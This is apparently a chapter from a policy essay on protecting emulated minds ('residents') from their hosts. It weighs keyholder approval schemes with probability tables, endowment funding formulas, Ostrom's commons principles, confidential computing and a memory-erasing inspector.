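### Tenure and keyholders

A statute could give each resident tenure, meaning a place for as long as she wanted one. The host could stop running her only with a court order, on grounds listed in the statute, such as a proven attack on another resident. To make this rule harder to evade, the host's software could block any pause or deletion until three of five keyholders, all working outside the host, had approved the order with their own digital keys. Loading one of her saved copies could require the same approval.

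If the statute forbade stopping residents but not slowing them, a host could obey it and still run a critic at a thousandth of natural speed, so that a calendar year would pass for her in under nine hours. Engineers would need to pause people without approval during a fire, but that permission should expire after a day or so. Restarting someone should need only one key, since otherwise three keyholders could keep her paused by doing nothing. The keyholders would also have to find out about a breach, so each resident's machine could send every keyholder a signed message every hour, and they could send somebody to the site if the messages stopped.

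Chomanski's objection to licences and inspections applies to keyholders too, since they would be the same fallible people as everybody else.

Dividing control doesn't require better people, though. It requires a wrongdoer to recruit more of them. If each of the five keyholders has a one in ten chance of approving an abusive order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is

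10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or a little under 1 per cent. With a single keyholder it would be 10 per cent. None of the five is any more honest than the single keyholder.

The protection shrinks quickly if some keyholders will do whatever a minister wants. The table assumes the others still have a one in ten chance of approving.

| Keyholders who obey the minister | Chance that an abusive order gets three approvals |
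|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5.2% |
| Two | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 100% |

If the minister appoints all five keyholders, he can choose people who will always obey him, and requiring five approvals then protects residents no better than requiring only his. If one minister in ten would abuse the power, the risk is back to 10 per cent, the same as with one key.

No one should appoint more than one keyholder. The supreme court, the largest opposition party, the residents' families, a medical association and a foreign government could choose one each. If two keyholders were obedient, requiring four approvals instead of three would reduce the chance of abuse from 27 per cent to about 3 per cent. But if the host could reach each keyholder only nine times out of ten, it would reach fewer than four of them in 8 per cent of genuine emergencies, and fewer than three in less than 1 per cent.

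Governments can also bypass appointment rules. In late 2015 Poland's president refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had validly elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and instead swore in three chosen by the new majority. Keyholders appointed by different bodies may also live in the same city and fear the same police.

A faction could repeal the statute or send in a technician to pull out a cable without anyone's approval. Tenure would therefore not last long, though the keyholders would at least know that something had happened, and the keyholder abroad could say so publicly.

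### An endowment instead of a budget

An endowment is money invested to pay for a purpose indefinitely. A resident funded by one would not depend on a legislature passing a budget every year, so a government shutdown or a minister looking for savings could not easily stop her. But an endowment limits only the funder's power, and the operator could still copy her, edit her or switch her off.

If her running costs are *C* a year, the investments earn a return of *r* above inflation, and running costs fall by a fraction *d* each year, the endowment needs to be about

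*E* = *C* / (*r* + *d*)

At the central estimate of $350 million a year, a fund that lasts forever would need $11.7 billion, assuming a 3 per cent return and no fall in costs. That is about as much as the whole public budget for Europe's seven Gigafactories. Funding only forty years would take about $8.1 billion, so a permanent fund requires less than 50 per cent more. If running costs fell by a tenth every year, $2.7 billion would be enough. But if a government set aside only that much and costs fell more slowly, the money would run out while the resident was still alive.

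Investments can also lose value. If a crash cut the endowment of a five-resident host by 30 per cent, the remaining income would pay for only three and a half residents. The host would need a larger fund than the formula gives, or a government guarantee, which would give the government back some of its old power.

The trustees who manage the money could do harm too, since pausing her would let almost the entire fund grow. The founding document should oblige them to spend whatever is needed to keep her running, and nobody who can vote to pause her should inherit the remaining money. Whoever appoints the trustees has the same advantage as the minister who appoints the keyholders.

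An endowment would work best under a negligent government, because its money would keep arriving when officials forgot about the residents. Its protection against a faction would depend on where the money was. In 2008 Argentina's government lawfully took over the country's private pension funds, which held tens of billions of dollars, through a vote in Congress. The endowment's trustees could keep its money abroad, but they couldn't spend it on a data centre that the faction had closed.

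### A commons run by its residents

The residents could also run the host as a commons, making the rules and hiring the engineers themselves. This would take the owner's and allotter's powers away from the government, but the engineers would still have direct access to the machines.

Ostrom found no specific rules that the lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had in common. She then identified eight more general design principles, which she checked against systems that failed. The table applies them to a residents' host.

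| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean for a host | Could residents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who is a member and which machines are theirs | Yes, if they have a rule about copies |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Members who use more running time contribute more | Hardly, while few of them can earn |
| Users help to make the rules | Residents vote on the timetable and on slowdowns | Yes, but paused residents can't vote |
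| Monitors answer to the users | Residents hire engineers to check the operator | Partly, since they can't check the engineers |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs a little, such as a day without a garden | Yes, but expulsion could be fatal |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A local panel hears quarrels within days | Yes between residents, less easily with the operator |
| The government recognises the right to organise | No official can overrule the association at will | Only if the government agrees |
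| Small groups nested in larger ones | Several hosts form a federation and share spare places | Yes, if there are several hosts |

The principles have a good record in studies of natural resource management. Michael Cox, then a graduate student, coded 33 studies that tested them. Of these, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly, and one strongly challenged them. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found the principles well supported. According to a summary by the Resilience Alliance, a research network, they also concluded that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it. No study covers anything like a data centre whose users live inside it.

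In the systems that lasted, sanctions were graduated, and the first penalty was often trivial. This surprised Ostrom, who had studied the police for fifteen years and knew the theory that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the crime. She thinks the first penalty served to show the offender and everyone else that somebody had noticed. Residents of a public host could easily do the same. A village can also banish a persistent thief, who then lives somewhere else, but a residents' association that expelled somebody with no other host to go to would be killing her or pausing her indefinitely.

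Residents would also need to talk to each other without the operator's permission. Ostrom describes laboratory experiments in which people overused a shared resource when they chose anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Every conversation between residents would pass through machines the operator ran, so an operator who wanted to stop them organising could choose not to deliver their messages.

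Firm rights seem to encourage people to watch over what they share. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which Ostrom cites, found that local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to check on each other, and that the forests they monitored were in better condition. This is some reason to give residents their rights before they have proved they can run a host.

The commons depends heavily on government recognition. Ostrom explains that where officials don't recognise a group's rules, any member who loses a vote can appeal to those officials, so the group has to rely almost entirely on unanimous decisions. Some groups have still lasted a long time without recognition, often in remote places. Residents couldn't do the same, because the chips for just one of them would draw up to 14 megawatts on the central estimate, about as much as ten thousand American homes. A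 faction could easily find a residents' host and switch it off from the nearest substation.

### Encrypted execution

Confidential computing, which the largest cloud companies already sell, protects a customer's data from the machine's owner as well as from outsiders, so it is one way to carry out Sandberg's suggestion of encrypting emulations. The Linux kernel documentation describes this as adding a "potentially misbehaving host" to the list of attackers.

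Confidential computing relies on a secret key kept inside the processor. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the protected area, so an engineer who looks at the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. Before a customer sends anything, the processor produces a signed report of which software is running, a step called remote attestation. The customer checks the report and only then sends the key that unlocks the data. A resident can't check the report until she is running, so a relative or trustee would have to do it for her.

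Nvidia has offered this on its H100 chips since June 2024, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey. But a resident would need about 20,000 chips working together. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its fast memory or the direct links between chips, so protected data has to take a slower route through the host computer. Nvidia's newer B100 encrypts both, but no cloud company was yet offering it with this protection, so nobody could measure how much the protection slowed it down.

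Encryption would limit a host's power to read residents, question copies of them and edit their minds. A host could still duplicate a resident's encrypted file, but couldn't run the duplicate without the key. It could block a message to a resident from her sister, but couldn't forge one if the two of them encrypted their messages. Resetting a resident to an earlier state is harder to prevent, because the host only needs to restore old encrypted data. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compare four processor designs and report that only one protects against such replays in memory.

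Encryption does not keep a resident running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system built to withstand an attacker who controls all of the host's software, but it does not aim to prevent denial of service because that attack is trivially easy.

Engineers disagree about whether a company that controls a host must also be able to deny its resources. One wrote on a Linux developers' mailing list that a cloud company's control over its resources is the same as the ability to deny them, and that everyone accepts this. Bilbao, writing from the chipmaker AMD, replied that he wouldn't rule out guarantees of availability and would like them as a customer. Such a guarantee could prevent the host's software from depriving a resident of processing time, but no chip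 can prevent somebody from cutting the power.

The protection against reading also has gaps, and a government is well placed to exploit them. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft by an American nonprofit, assumes the cloud company's software is hostile, although the company keeps physical control of the machines. The survey finds that chipmakers have favored speed over resistance to physical attacks. Bertani et al. also say that none of the four designs tries to prevent side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing. An operator with a laboratory and unlimited time could try both kinds of attack, and could perhaps force the chip's manufacturer to help. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing isn't enough on its own to secure a system.

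Somebody outside also has to hold the resident's encryption key, since she can't supply it while paused. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into five parts so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. The five keyholders could each take a part. This would be a much stronger control than requiring their approval for a pause, because a technician could pause her by pulling out a cable but couldn't read her encrypted file without the key. But if the keyholders lost three parts, nobody could rebuild the key or run her again.

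Encryption may be the most valuable of the six protections against a faction, even though it can't keep anyone alive. The worst thing a faction could do is torment a resident or her copies, and it would need the key to do that. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if encryption meant that a faction could do no worse than switch a resident off, an outcome worth 0, the average value of a public place would rise from 16 to 66. The faction could still keep the file until it broke the encryption or arrested three keyholders.

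### An inspector who forgets

Encryption would also shut out anyone looking for abuse. Bostrom and Shulman expect that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide in a digital world. Using it to protect residents from a prying host would therefore make it harder to rescue residents whose host mistreats them.

Their inspector, a digital mind that reports on crimes and then discards its memories, is a solution to this problem. The keyholders could check by remote attestation that it was the version everyone had agreed on, then let it into the protected area as software. Inside, it would see everything, including the resident's private thoughts. It would send out a single message, perhaps only "crime" or "no crime", and the machine would then erase the inspector, so it could guarantee forgetting what it saw in a way a human inspector could not.

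Even a one-word answer can reveal a lot if officials can choose the question. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person in a million. An official who could send in the inspector as often as he liked, asking about a different name each time, would soon learn whom a journalist had spoken to. The inspector should therefore ask the same fixed list of questions at every visit, such as whether anyone inside is a copy made without consent.

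A faction would want to change the list, for instance by adding criticism of the government. Publishing the inspector's code would let people see the change but not stop it. Requiring the keyholders to approve any new version would help, as long as the faction hadn't appointed them.

Residents would also have to trust whoever wrote the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between rivals. If the rivals build one together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, which makes a hidden function less likely. For a host, this would mean the residents' association writes the inspector and the government's engineers check it. This arrangement fails if the residents can't write a good enough inspector.

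An inspector might also miss a subtle edit. If a host had made a resident slightly more trusting, she would say she was content, and her mind would show no sign of distress. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. Once a year, the keyholders could wake last year's version, show her what her present self says and does, and ask whether she recognises herself. An hour of this would cost $40,000 on the central estimate. Ordinary experience also changes people, so she might object to a change that her later self had good reasons for. After the hour, the keyholders would also be responsible for a second person, who might not want to be switched off.
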